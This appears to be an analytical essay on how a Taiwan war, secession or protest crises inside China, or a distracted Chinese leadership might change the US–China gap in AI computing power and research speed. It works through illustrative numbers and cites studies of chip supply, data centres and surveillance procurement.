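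Chinese developers have been preparing for a similar loss of chips since the American export controls of 2022, though not with a war in mind, by turning to Huawei's chips and methods that need less computing power. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Chinese regulators are considering a rule that would stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from using foreign foundries, including TSMC, to make their advanced chips. The rule would be pointless if Chinese firms already couldn't order from abroad, so Taiwan is presumably still supplying them with some chips that fall below the American limits.

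These adaptations have been expensive. In 2024 the head of Huawei's cloud business acknowledged that China had limited computing power, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick report that DeepSeek had to delay a model because it didn't have enough. Yadav and Reason estimated that training a frontier model on older chips might cost up to 10 or 20 times as much as on the newest ones, though perhaps much less. A government could pay that for a few important models, but probably not for a whole industry.

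The export controls have thus left China with less computing power but also made it less vulnerable to a shutdown of Taiwan's chip factories. A company that already trains on Chinese chips has less to lose if the foreign supply ends. The Straits Times notes the irony that the controls may have made disrupting America's supply less damaging to Beijing.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 10. In peacetime, each would add an amount equal to its starting stock every year. After two years, the United States would have 300 units and China would have 30.

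Suppose Taiwan's factories stopped and the United States could still add 10% of the computing power it otherwise would have, thanks to Intel and factories in Arizona. Suppose China could still add 50%, because Chinese factories make that share. The United States would then add 10 units a year and China would add 5. After two years, the United States would have 120 units instead of 300, and China would have 20 instead of 30. China's slowdown would be severe, leaving it with a third less computing power than it would have had. But the United States would have 60% less, and its lead would fall from 10 times China's computing power to 6 times.

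Let *a* be the share of American additions that survives and *c* the Chinese share. After two years the American advantage is

10 × (1 + 2*a*) / (1 + 2*c*).

The fraction is greater than one only when *a* is greater than *c*. So if both countries expand their stock by the same proportion, the American advantage grows only if a larger share of American additions than Chinese additions survives. This holds whatever the starting advantage. If the United States started with the 16-fold advantage that the think tank IFP estimates, the same shock would reduce it to 9.6-fold.

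| Case (invented numbers) | US additions that survive | Chinese additions that survive | US stock after two years | China's stock after two years | US advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war | 100% | 100% | 300 | 30 | 10 times |
| Chinese factories keep half of China's supply going | 10% | 50% | 120 | 20 | 6 times |
| Both keep the same share | 10% | 10% | 120 | 12 | 10 times |
| China gets nothing new | 10% | 0% | 120 | 10 | 12 times |
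| No packaging outside Taiwan | 0% | 50% | 100 | 20 | 5 times |
| Arizona packages its own chips | 40% | 20% | 180 | 14 | 12.9 times |

If only 10% of China's additions survive, China ends up with 12 units instead of 30 and gains no ground on the United States. Even if China gets no new chips, the American advantage rises only to 12 times, because the United States has lost most of its own supply. That advantage would grow much more only if American factories could work without Taiwan.

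If half of China's new compute came from its own factories before the war, losing foreign chips would leave it with about 50% of its prewar supply of new compute. For that to fall to 10%, the war would also have to stop four fifths of Chinese production, and shortages of memory and spare parts probably couldn't do that within a year or two. If Chinese factories had supplied only a fifth of the new compute, losing half of their production would be enough to reach 10%.

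On the evidence from late 2026, *c* looks larger than *a*. American developers depend on Taiwan for packaging as well as fabrication, while Chinese developers have spent four years building a separate but inferior chip supply. So *Superintelligence Strategy* seems right for now about the direction of the effect. Whether Western AI would suffer "much more" depends on Chinese production figures that nobody outside China can check. The replies are right about the stock, because the United States stays well ahead in every row of the table.

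The rule must be adjusted when the two countries' computing stocks grow at different rates. If China would normally add 1.5 times its stock each year and the United States would add an amount equal to its stock, the share of normal additions that the United States keeps would have to be 1.5 times the share China keeps of its own to leave the advantage unchanged.

A war could also shrink the ratio of American to Chinese compute while increasing the time China needs to catch up. If China's compute doubles every year, it needs about 3.3 years to grow tenfold and reach the present American level. If a war cuts its growth to 50% a year, it needs about 4.4 years to grow even sixfold. The longer delay would matter less if Chinese developers could keep learning from American models.

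### A forum model of an invasion

*Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* tries to work out the consequences in more detail. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, and "aligned" means that it does what people intend.) The post takes its numbers from *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, and follows that scenario's fictional leading developers, OpenBrain in the US and DeepCent in China.

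In the model, OpenBrain has about nine times DeepCent's compute in May 2025. OpenBrain's compute then grows by a factor of 3.4 a year and DeepCent's by a factor of five, so DeepCent would catch up in January 2031 even without an invasion. An invasion cuts the flow of new chips to OpenBrain by a factor of 12 to 18, but the US government gives OpenBrain the computers of its American rivals, which multiplies its compute by 2.5. DeepCent gets the same boost in May 2026, when China merges its companies' computers. In one version of the model, research speed is proportional to compute. In the other, it is proportional to the square root of compute, so four times the compute only doubles the speed.

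Under the square-root version, an invasion in March 2026 leaves the United States with a lead of three months, and one in November 2026 leaves it with a lead of eight months. Both results also assume that China steals OpenBrain's best model in January 2027. According to the post, the American lead would survive the invasion without the theft, so the theft does more to shrink the lead than the loss of the factories does.

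A bigger problem is that the simulation's code cuts only the American chip supply, although the text of the post leaves both countries with only their domestic chips. DeepCent's compute keeps growing fivefold every year, so in the terms of the worked example, *c* is 100%.

The result depends heavily on that assumption. In the version where an invasion in November 2026 cuts OpenBrain's compute additions 18-fold, DeepCent's compute passes OpenBrain's about 13 months after the attack. If the invasion also halves DeepCent's additions, with everything else the same, DeepCent takes about a year and a half to pass OpenBrain. If it cuts both companies' additions 18-fold, DeepCent takes more than four years. China still catches up eventually, but only because its surviving production is assumed to grow faster.

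Both invasion dates have passed without an invasion, so the forecasts are obsolete, but the post's point about mergers is still useful. A government can't replace missing chips quickly, but it can take existing ones from several companies and give them to one. That would more than double the leading project's compute without changing the national stock, and Beijing could do it too.

### How long would recovery take?

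The worked example stops after two years, but nobody knows how long the shortage would last. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one estimate that other firms would catch up with TSMC in 20 months, and another, from an older discussion, that world microprocessor production would fall to "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years".

The estimates describe different tasks. Catching up with TSMC means one competitor learning to make chips as good as TSMC's. The 15-year estimate is for rebuilding an entire industry, including suppliers of specialised materials and engineers who can get good yields. Taiwan is hard to replace largely because of the engineers there. Foreign toolmakers keep their own staff beside TSMC's fabs, and the fabs in Arizona rely on engineers from Taiwan.

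TSMC's record in Arizona gives a rough check on the twenty-month figure. Its first fab there took more than four years to go from announcement in 2020 to volume production in late 2024, in peacetime and with TSMC's Taiwanese experts available. But the second fab should need only about a year between the arrival of its equipment and mass production. Twenty months is therefore believable for a factory whose building already stands when the war begins. It looks optimistic for a new factory, and more so for replacing Taiwan's whole output.

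Fifteen years looks too long for AI chips in particular. The discussion behind that estimate took place before the Arizona fab opened. AI developers also need only part of the world's advanced capacity, and they could outbid phone and car makers for whatever was left at Samsung and Intel. A shortage of several years seems the most reasonable guess. Tom's Hardware reports a similar estimate from a researcher at the body that runs Hsinchu Science Park, where TSMC has six major fabs. He thinks a single missile there could halt iPhone production for several years.

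A longer shortage would slowly shrink the American lead, because existing chips would make up less of each country's computing power and new chips from the surviving factories would make up more. With the earlier shares of 10% and 50%, the United States would be 6.4 times ahead after a 20-month shortage. After 15 years the lead would be 2.9 times, ignoring that chips wear out. But the United States would have strong reason to spend heavily on new fabs long before then, so *a* would be unlikely to stay at 10%.

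### Destroyed, captured or bargained over

So far Taiwan's factories have simply stopped. How they stopped would also affect the outcome.

In a shooting war, one side or the other would probably destroy much of Taiwan's chip industry. Taiwan might do it deliberately. Yadav and Reason think a threat to blow up the fabs would do little to deter Beijing, which wants the island for political reasons. They find quiet sabotage of key machines more believable, as a last resort. Either way, nobody gets the chips, and the result is the same as in the worked example, but with a risk of escalation. If China responded by disabling the fabs in Arizona, perhaps with a cyberattack, the United States would probably strike Chinese fabs in return. With neither side able to make chips, their relative computing power would stay at the ratio of their existing stocks, which favours the United States.

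Capture would be much worse for the American side if China could get the factories running again. China would need cooperation from TSMC's engineers, as well as spare parts, materials and service from abroad. Without constant attention, ASML's machines might not run properly for even a day. Many engineers would have left or would refuse to help. Yadav and Reason consider an organised evacuation of key staff unlikely, because it would work only if someone correctly identified the irreplaceable people and they were willing to return if needed. Yadav and Reason also doubt that other countries would keep sanctions in place for long, so foreign supplies might eventually resume.

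Restoring even part of the factories' output would help China narrow the gap a lot. In the worked example, the United States loses 90 units of new computing power a year. If China restored a fifth of that output for its own use, it would gain 18 units a year on top of its own 5. After two years it would have 56 units to America's 120, cutting America's advantage to about 2 times. But restoring that much after a war would take far longer than two years, and China might never reach a fifth.

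The factories could also survive a crisis that ends in a settlement. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* describes a scenario in which China imposes a blockade or takes some outlying islands, and the United States secures peace by loosening export controls or giving China access to TSMC's or ASML's technology. An American government that didn't think advanced AI especially important might see this as a minor concession, or even as a new market for American firms. Suppose the United States kept all its additions and the deal tripled China's. After two years the American stock of computing power would be 300 and the Chinese stock 70. That 4.3-fold advantage is smaller than if the factories had stopped under the original assumptions, so a crisis with hardly any damage could help Chinese AI more than a destructive war would.

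If China invaded Taiwan and failed, which is the usual form of the blunder, Taiwan would stay outside Beijing's control and a generous settlement would be less likely. Chips from any factories Taiwan repaired would go to the United States and its partners. The American advantage would probably shrink while the factories were idle and grow again once they reopened. Chinese developers would still be waiting for sanctions to end. The United States would gain its extra lead several years after the war began, and only if the factories could be repaired.

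## Could a secession crisis inside China have the same effect?

Unlike a war over Taiwan, a crisis confined to mainland China would leave the island's chip factories running, so American laboratories could work at close to their normal pace. Almost any research time that Chinese laboratories lost would then lengthen the American lead. If an internal crisis disrupted Chinese laboratories' work, it could therefore lengthen the lead more than a war would, even if the crisis were much smaller.

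Four events could count as such a crisis. In a regional secession, people in a place such as Xinjiang or Tibet try to leave the state. In a mass protest, crowds demand new policies or new leaders but don't want to leave the state. In a leadership split, senior party or army figures turn against one another. In a state collapse, the central government can no longer pay or command its own officials. One can grow into another, but each would deprive AI research of different things. The table gives each an invented severity and length, and assumes American research doesn't slow down.

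| Crisis | Main loss to AI research | Speed lost | Length | Added American lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revolt in Xinjiang or Tibet | Some remote data centres | 5% | 6 months | 0.3 months |
| Mass protest in the big cities | Working days, access to campuses | 50% | 1 month | 0.5 months |
| Split in the leadership | Funding and official backing | 20% | 12 months | 2.4 months |
| State collapse | Pay, electricity, chip imports and staff | 80% | 24 months | 19 months |

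Current estimates of the lead differ by several months, which is more than the first two rows add to it. In a purely internal crisis, Chinese laboratories would also keep their access to American models, which would help them catch up afterwards.

### Xinjiang and Tibet

Xinjiang and Tibet make up about 30% of China's territory but have only 2% of its people. The 2020 census counted 25.9 million residents in Xinjiang, about 45% of them Uyghurs and 42% Han Chinese, and 3.6 million in Tibet. Xinjiang produced about 1.5% of China's GDP in 2024 and Tibet 0.2%, according to official figures. Losing either region would be a political disaster for the party and would deprive China of minerals, energy and a long stretch of border.

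Hardly any frontier AI research takes place in Xinjiang. ByteDance, Z.ai and Moonshot are based in Beijing, Alibaba and DeepSeek in Hangzhou, and Tencent in Shenzhen. The universities that train many of their researchers, such as Tsinghua, Peking and Zhejiang, are in the same eastern cities. Beijing is about 2,400 kilometres from Xinjiang's capital, Urumqi.

Beijing has contained serious unrest in both regions before. In March 2008, protests in Lhasa, the Tibetan capital, turned into a deadly riot and spread to Tibetan areas of Gansu, Qinghai and Sichuan. The government sent in security forces, shut out foreign journalists and held the Olympic Games on schedule five months later. In July 2009, riots between Uyghurs and Han Chinese in Urumqi killed 197 people by the official count. President Hu Jintao left a G8 summit in Italy to deal with the crisis, and the government cut most of Xinjiang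 off from the internet for about ten months. China's economy grew by more than 9% in both years.

These cases show that Beijing can keep a regional revolt away from the main economic centres, but with great harm to the people who live in the region. They can't show how a revolt would affect frontier AI, which barely existed at the time. The same internet shutdown would matter more now, because developers need fast connections to any computers they keep in western China.

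### Data centres in the west and north

China launched a national plan, "Eastern Data, Western Computing", in February 2022 to process data from the rich east in western regions, where renewable energy is plentiful and the air is cooler. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes a network of eight hubs and ten clusters of data centres. Three hubs serve the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong's big cities, and a fourth serves Chengdu and Chongqing in the south-west. The other four are in Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia, and none of the eight is in Xinjiang or Tibet.

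Much of the computing power has stayed near the eastern cities anyway. ChinaTalk's *"Eastern Data, Western Compute" is Fake* uses 2025 data from a government research institute to list the ten provinces and cities with the most chips, and only two of them, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, have remote hubs. Even the official hubs are often close to a big city. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* cites clusters in Zhangjiakou, near Beijing, and Shaoguan, north of Guangzhou.

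Cheap western electricity saves developers less than the plan's supporters expected. ChinaTalk reports an estimate that electricity makes up only about 5% of the total cost of a 400-megawatt data centre over three years, since chips and construction cost far more. Developers also struggle to find technicians for remote sites, and sending data across the country causes delays. Losing a centre like one in a western city would do little harm, because developers had filled less than half its racks and the servers already installed were running at less than 30% of capacity.

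Some western hubs are large, though. Qingyang, in Gansu, had more than 100,000 petaflops of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to the state newspaper China Daily, and the province aimed to exceed 150,000 in 2026. (A petaflop is a million billion calculations a second.) Qingyang's figure is a third of the 2025 national target in an official plan translated by Georgetown University's CSET. That probably exaggerates Qingyang's share, because AI chips can do many more rough calculations per second than precise ones, and the two figures may not count the same kind. Qingyang is also on the other side of Gansu from the Tibetan areas that rose up in 2008.

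Inner Mongolia has a large stock of chips and a recent ethnic grievance. In 2020 Mongol families there boycotted schools after the government replaced Mongolian with Mandarin in several subjects. The authorities ended the boycott within weeks. Fewer than a fifth of the region's people are Mongols, so a serious attempt to leave China seems very unlikely. But strikes or sabotage near the region's data centres would harm AI developers more than similar trouble in Tibet.

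Xinjiang could become more important if its data centre plans succeed. According to The Decoder, Bloomberg found plans in 2025 for 39 data centres in Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai that would use more than 115,000 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. American export controls covered both models. About 70% of the capacity would go into one state-backed complex near Yiwu, in the Gobi Desert. Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* names DeepSeek among the companies that might train language models in the new centres.

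If the developers filled the Yiwu complex as planned, it would hold about 80,000 chips, some 40 times as many as DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Losing it to a revolt would then be a significant setback. But RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that American officials doubted China could obtain so many restricted chips. Xinjiang wasn't among the top ten locations for chips in 2025. The government could also protect the complex with soldiers, exempt its connections from an internet shutdown or, if necessary, move the servers east by lorry.

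### Protest where the researchers live

Protests in Beijing, Hangzhou or Shenzhen could reach AI researchers directly. The closest recent example came in November 2022, after an apartment fire in Urumqi killed ten people. Many Chinese people blamed COVID-19 lockdown barriers for the deaths, though officials denied that the barriers were to blame. Protests spread to Shanghai, Beijing and dozens of universities, including Tsinghua. The 2009 riots had stayed mostly regional, but in 2022 people across China shared the grievance because they were living under similar restrictions.

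The police dispersed the crowds, and within two weeks of the fire the government dropped most of its COVID-19 controls. Greitens and colleagues see the protests as evidence that surveillance can't always predict a public backlash, but also that the security services can handle many local disturbances at once. Dropping the controls must have helped calm the protests too. A government can lift a lockdown more easily than it can grant a region independence, so the 2022 protests are weaker evidence of how Beijing would respond to a secession crisis.

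Beijing treated the 2019 protest movement in Hong Kong as a separatist threat, although most protesters weren't demanding independence. In November, after months of street fighting, the Chinese technology company Alibaba still raised about $11 billion by selling shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange. That same month, police besieged protesters at one of the city's universities.

Controls imposed to prevent protest might harm research more than the protests themselves. Universities already instruct staff, in their emergency plans, to watch students' attendance, dormitory life and online posts. During the pandemic, the authorities isolated and supplied campuses fairly easily. If they did so again, academic laboratories would suffer first, while company staff could probably keep working. A crackdown on software used to get round China's internet censorship could affect companies too, because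 their researchers need foreign papers, code and models. The government could issue exemptions here as well.

### A war and a revolt at the same time

Chinese military planners worry that unrest might break out during a war. A chapter by Greitens and Jake Rinaldi, a political scientist at RAND, in the German Marshall Fund report by Greitens and colleagues describes their fear of a "chain reaction" in which foreign enemies cause trouble on China's other borders, or work with separatists inside the country, while the army is fighting over Taiwan. If that happened, the secession crisis would be one of the war's effects, so estimates of the odds of a Chinese slowdown shouldn't count the two as separate chances.

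The party wants the police to handle unrest at home so that the army can fight. In February 2025 the leadership issued a National Emergency Comprehensive Response Plan, which would apply to a war over Taiwan, though it isn't specifically about one. The plan groups protests, terrorism, and ethnic and religious incidents together and puts the Ministry of Public Security in charge of them. Local officials have to find possible causes of unrest early, and one set of instructions calls for keeping "economic grievances from becoming political problems". The People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force of 500,000, would support the ordinary police.

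Greitens and Rinaldi conclude that this system could probably contain unrest during a short war fought outside the mainland, or disturbances limited to a few places. Their evidence comes mostly from official documents, and they acknowledge that it is hard to predict how well so many agencies would work together in a real crisis. But the system has had some practice, because the government enforced its zero-COVID policy for years.

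They are less confident about a long war that reaches the mainland, which they add to the report's two main scenarios. Local police headquarters often house the computers that combine camera footage with identity records and blacklists. If a strike destroyed a headquarters, the police in that area could lose most of their ability to track people. Each locality runs its own system, so the failure shouldn't spread. But police forces elsewhere might be unwilling to help because they would be short of money and worried about unrest in their own areas.

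In such a war, food could run short even if the country had enough, as it did during Shanghai's lockdown in April 2022, when closed roads and checkpoints blocked deliveries. At the same time, families would learn of casualties despite censorship, and people would flee damaged cities. Greitens and Rinaldi expect heavy security to continue well after the fighting stops, so restrictions on travel and the internet could slow research for longer than the war lasts.

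This seems the most believable way for popular unrest to disrupt frontier research. Hangzhou and Shenzhen are both near the coast facing Taiwan, and officials there would have to choose between guarding data centres, repairing power lines and feeding people. However, most of the damage to AI would come from the war, and unrest would mainly delay the repairs.

### A divided leadership or a collapsing state

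A struggle among China's leaders could slow research even without protests. Data centres would keep running and researchers would stay in their jobs, at least at first. But a company whose political allies were defeated might lose its state contracts, bank loans or permission to import chips. Investors might wait to see who won before putting in more money.

Alibaba's history suggests that a large company can survive this kind of trouble. Its founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulators in October 2020 and then disappeared from public view for about three months. Regulators stopped Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant Group, from going public, and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion the following year. Alibaba still became one of China's leading AI developers. A young firm that depends on a few investors would be easier to ruin, and a long power struggle would threaten many companies at once.

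State collapse would deprive frontier research of nearly everything it needs. Salaries would lose their value, and electricity supplies and chip contracts would become unreliable. Researchers with foreign job offers would leave, some of them for the American laboratories that were already ahead. China's published models would survive because people around the world have downloaded copies, but their developers might never train successors.

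The break-up of the Soviet Union is the obvious precedent, but Russians were only about half of the Soviet population, while Han Chinese are about 91% of China's. China could lose Xinjiang and Tibet and still keep almost all of its people and economy. A regional revolt would therefore threaten AI research much more by signaling that Beijing was losing control elsewhere than by taking territory.

### Unrest that pays for AI

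Unrest can also increase spending on AI. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Chinese police buy more facial-recognition systems after local unrest, and whether their suppliers then produce more software. The researchers took 9,267 protests, political demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from a worldwide database of news reports, and matched them with almost three million government contracts and the software that 7,837 facial-recognition companies had registered.

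Police bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest. The researchers compared prefectures, the level of government below the province, quarter by quarter. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much something usually varies, police purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Prefectures with more unrest might have been planning to buy more anyway, so the researchers also used weather, such as thunder, which can affect whether people protest on a particular day but is unlikely to change police budgets directly. When they counted only the unrest that weather helped predict, the effect on purchases was about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

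The systems also seemed to help the police limit unrest. Where the police owned one standard deviation more facial-recognition AI, weather that favoured protest had about a quarter less effect on unrest. In places that had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by about half. AI purchases by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no clear difference. If these results are right, containing a local revolt should be easier now than it was in 2009.

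Two years after winning their first police contract in a prefecture with above-average unrest, facial-recognition companies had produced about ten more pieces of software than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. About five of these were commercial products. The companies also became more likely to start exporting, by between 3.2 and 3.9 percentage points. The software findings held when Beraja and colleagues left out contracts from Xinjiang, and they found no sign that other facial-recognition firms lost out.

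Any government contract might help a company, so the researchers also compared police contracts with contracts from other agencies in equally restless places. Police suppliers still produced almost ten more pieces of software in the simplest comparison. The difference fell to about four after the researchers allowed for company size and contract value, and it was then statistically significant only when they used weather to identify restless places. The innovation effect is therefore less certain than it appears from the headline figure.

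The study is weaker evidence about frontier AI than its title might imply. Beraja and colleagues counted software products, most of which, they acknowledge, are small improvements on existing technology. They also looked only at facial-recognition companies, so they couldn't tell whether engineers and money moved there from other kinds of AI. And the unrest they studied was local, and Beijing could still pay its bills, which might not be true in a national crisis.

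One likely reason for the extra innovation is that police contracts gave companies access to data. A contract in the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang called for a system covering at least 30 million people. Collections of faces help a company improve facial recognition, but they would do little for a language model that writes software or proves theorems. A police department also can't supply the chips those models' developers need, and it might compete for them, since a bigger surveillance network needs more computing power.

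Police might still become useful customers for language models, which can read millions of posts and summarise reports from informants. A few large contracts would noticeably increase the revenue of a developer that earns as little as Z.ai. That money could support general research as well as surveillance, though nobody seems to have measured how much it does.

A company that sells to the police can also lose its foreign suppliers. In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and Hikvision on a blacklist that restricts exports of American technology to them, because of their part in the surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. After a new revolt, the US could also blacklist language-model developers that helped to suppress it. Z.ai would lose less than most, because it has been on the same blacklist since January 2025.

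## Does Chinese AI research depend on the leadership's attention?

A war or a revolt would take up the time of the few people at the top of the Chinese Communist Party, but this would slow AI research only if laboratories needed new decisions from them. The scenario assumes that research would suffer, which is easy to doubt because most policies keep working while the people who ordered them are busy. Banks go on lending to favoured industries, and ministries go on carrying out last year's plan.

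One crude measure of the leadership's attention is what the Politburo, the party's two dozen most senior officials, studies. It hears an expert lecture on one policy subject roughly every six weeks. It held a session on AI in October 2018 and the next one on 25 April 2025, according to the notes to the English translation of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). At that rate, it probably held about 50 sessions on other subjects in between. Over those six and a half years, Chinese developers went from facial recognition to language models that rivalled American ones. Leaders can follow a subject without a lecture on it, so the gap doesn't show that they ignored AI. But it suggests that AI research can advance for years without being at the top of their agenda.

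### Who decides what

In March 2023 the party created a Central Science and Technology Commission. According to MacroPolo (2024), the Ministry of Science and Technology now serves as the commission's office, and the commission has decision-making authority at the level of the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group that runs the country. *Reading the Tea Leaves on China's New Central Science and Technology Commission* (Goodrich, 2024) calls the commission secretive, so outsiders know little about how it settles disputes.

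Ding Xuexiang, the sixth-ranked member of the Standing Committee, heads the commission instead of President Xi Jinping. Zheng, in *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology*, took the appointment as a sign that Xi was delegating more. If Xi spent a year on a war, a senior official would still be in charge of science, but Ding is also executive vice-premier, and a national emergency would probably keep him busy too.

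Ministries turn the leadership's priorities into rules. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the main economic planning body, coordinates the AI+ Initiative. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, decides which chatbots companies may offer the public and what the chatbots may say about politics.

Local governments provide much of the practical support. They pay for data centres, run investment funds and back research institutes such as the Shanghai AI Lab, which High Capacity describes as important for basic research and training. Cheng (2025) found that local governments steer AI companies towards Beijing's goals mostly with financial support and less often with commands. Local subsidies can therefore continue without the Politburo's attention, as long as local governments have the money.

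Companies do most of the frontier research. RAND's *Full Stack* credits private technology firms with most of the recent growth in Chinese AI, although state support has helped. At the 2025 study session, Xi called for an innovation system "led by enterprises". DeepSeek and Alibaba design their own models, hire their own staff and, as long as they have the chips, start most training runs without asking the central government.

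### Which decisions have to wait

The table sorts the main decisions by who makes them. The last column is an inference about what would happen in a crisis that took up most of the leadership's time.

| Decision | Who usually makes it | Likely effect of a distracted leadership |
|---|---|---|
| Model design, hiring, most training runs | Companies | None |
| Approval of new chatbots | CAC | Little, because approval is routine |
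| Subsidised computing for local firms | Provinces and cities | Little, while their money lasts |
| Chip subsidies worth tens of billions of dollars | Top leaders | Delay |
| Talks with Washington over export controls | Top leaders | Delay, or a place in wider crisis talks |
| Electricity for data centres during a shortage | Ministries, or top leaders if ministries disagree | Delay, or a ruling in favour of homes and arms factories |
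| Large purchases of sensitive foreign chips | Regulators, with guidance from the top | Delay, or no new ban |

How much AI research depends on leaders' attention depends largely on what happens when nobody makes a decision. Training runs go ahead unless someone stops them, while subsidies need approval. Some approvals have also become routine. Companies registered 238 generative AI services with the CAC in 2024, up from 64 in 2023 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and top leaders probably looked at few of them.

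The delays would also affect research at different speeds. A chip factory takes years to build, so holding up its subsidy for six months would hardly affect research during the crisis, but would mean fewer chips several years later. Holding up permission to buy foreign chips would matter much sooner, because a company can use them within months of delivery. This second kind of delay would matter more in a crisis at home than in a war over Taiwan, which would probably end those sales anyway.

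Distraction could also help Chinese AI research, because leaders with less time for AI might issue fewer orders that slow it down. In September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Beijing wanted them to use Chinese chips, but the order left them with less computing power in the short run.

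A distracted leadership could therefore stall decisions, delegate them to officials who carry on much as before, or interfere less. To illustrate the size of these effects with invented numbers, suppose that 20% of Chinese laboratories' research speed depends on new approvals from the top, and a crisis holds up half of those approvals for a year. Research then runs at 90% of its normal pace, and the American lead grows by 1.2 months if American research doesn't slow down. If Ding or the ministries take over the decisions, the lead hardly changes. If the leadership would otherwise have spent the year on a regulatory campaign that slowed laboratories by 5%, the distraction prevents a delay of 0.6 months.

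Existing restrictions would mostly stay in force because lower officials enforce them. Enforcement might become stricter, since an official who can't reach a superior has little to gain from approving something unusual and may refuse.

### The campaign against technology firms

Close attention from China's leaders hurt the country's technology companies from late 2020 to the end of 2022. The public campaign against them began in November 2020 with measures against Ant Group and Alibaba. In 2021, regulators opened a cybersecurity investigation into Didi, a ride-hailing company, within days of its American stock market listing. State entities took board seats at some firms. The campaign wound down in January 2023, when a central bank official announced that investigations into the financial businesses of 14 internet platforms were ending, according to MERICS's *End of tech crackdown + Covid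 policy + Diplomatic repackaging*.

According to the Carnegie Endowment, the leadership felt secure enough to regulate strictly. The economy grew by 8.4% in 2021, and Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition. Many in the party believed that China had largely caught up with the United States in AI and that strict rules wouldn't hold it back. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 suggested that they had judged China's progress in AI by the wrong measures.

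The campaign could count as a strategic blunder that involved no war, though this is disputable because the party also gained something it wanted. MERICS judged that Beijing seemed to have brought its big digital companies under control and into line with national goals.

There seems to be no good estimate of how much the campaign slowed AI research. Chinese developers trailed OpenAI when it ended, but so did most American companies, so the gap alone is weak evidence that the campaign slowed them. The campaign mainly targeted finance, shopping and transport businesses, and some investors may have moved their money from those into AI. Any harm came from close attention combined with a bad policy, so a distracted leadership might have done less damage.

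The events that followed suggest that a crisis can loosen the rules. In April 2023 the CAC published draft rules for generative AI that required all training data and outputs to be true and accurate, which no developer could achieve. Scholars proposed changes, and the search company Baidu lobbied quietly. The final version, published three months later, was noticeably softer. The NDRC, which gives more priority to growth, signed it second among seven agencies, and in Chinese politics the order of signatures indicates influence.

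According to the Carnegie Endowment, China's leaders tend to tighten control when they feel technologically strong and the economy is growing, and to interfere less with companies when they feel weak. If that pattern held, a failed war that left China poorer and further behind in technology would lead to lighter regulation of AI developers. But the pattern is based on only eight years of policy, and the Carnegie Endowment adds that geopolitical tension or fears for domestic stability could shift the balance. Both would be present after a lost war, and leaders who feared for their own positions might care more about controlling what chatbots told people than about growth.

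### Zero-COVID

From 2020 to December 2022, China's zero-COVID policy used lockdowns and mass testing to try to stop every outbreak. This was reasonable at first, when nobody had a vaccine. By 2022 China had vaccines, and the Omicron variant spread too easily to contain without enormous disruption. In May 2022 the head of the World Health Organization publicly called the policy unsustainable. Beijing kept it for another seven months, then dropped it within weeks, before enough old people had received booster shots. The policy's last year therefore fits the definition of a strategic blunder better than the technology campaign does, and neither involved a war.

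The cost was large by peacetime standards. China's economy grew by 3.1% in 2022, short of the government's target of about 5.5%. Youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, and the Carnegie Endowment reports that many local governments couldn't pay salaries. Still, the shortfall of 2.4 percentage points is less than a quarter of the 11% of GDP that Bloomberg Economics estimates China would lose in a war with the United States.

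Zero-COVID is probably the best available test of whether distracting the leadership slows AI research, since it occupied officials at every level for three years. Research continued during that time. In the spring and early summer of 2022, while Beijing was closing restaurants and offices to contain an outbreak, researchers at Tsinghua University and Z.ai trained a large language model called GLM-130B, which they released that August. This shows that a team could still complete a major training run, but one example isn't enough to show that research kept its normal pace.

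Chip subsidies did stall. Officials had been discussing up to 1 trillion yuan ($145 billion) in new support for the industry, but in January 2023 Bloomberg's *Battered by Covid, China Hits Pause on Giant Chip Spending* reported that Beijing had paused large investments. The article's unnamed sources describe a government that had spent heavily on COVID and was taking in less from taxes and land sales, not leaders who were too busy to decide.

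Leaders were also unhappy with the results of their earlier spending. The government's main chip fund, set up in 2014 and known as the Big Fund, had raised about $45 billion without producing the breakthroughs they wanted. In the summer of 2022 they ordered corruption investigations into leading figures in the industry. The money stopped even though Xi was clearly paying attention. He had promised faster progress on key technologies three months before the article appeared.

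The pause was temporary. In May 2024 Beijing set up a third phase of the Big Fund with capital of 344 billion yuan, about a third of the largest sum under discussion in 2022. Local governments have taken longer to recover. RAND's *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* finds that tighter local budgets have left less room for subsidies since about 2021–22. If a future blunder followed the same course, money would remain short for years after the leadership's attention returned.

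### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is the strongest evidence that Chinese AI can advance without the leadership's attention. It grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou that used machine learning to trade shares. High-Flyer's co-founder, Liang Wenfeng, built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips during the technology campaign and the pandemic, before the American export controls of October 2022. He launched DeepSeek as a separate company in 2023. Trading profits paid for the research, so the firm didn't need money from a state fund or outside investors.

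DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1 the following month. The Carnegie Endowment thinks DeepSeek's success surprised China's leaders. They had helped the company indirectly, through the universities that trained its staff and the grid that powered its computers, but those are long-standing commitments that don't need a Politburo decision each year.

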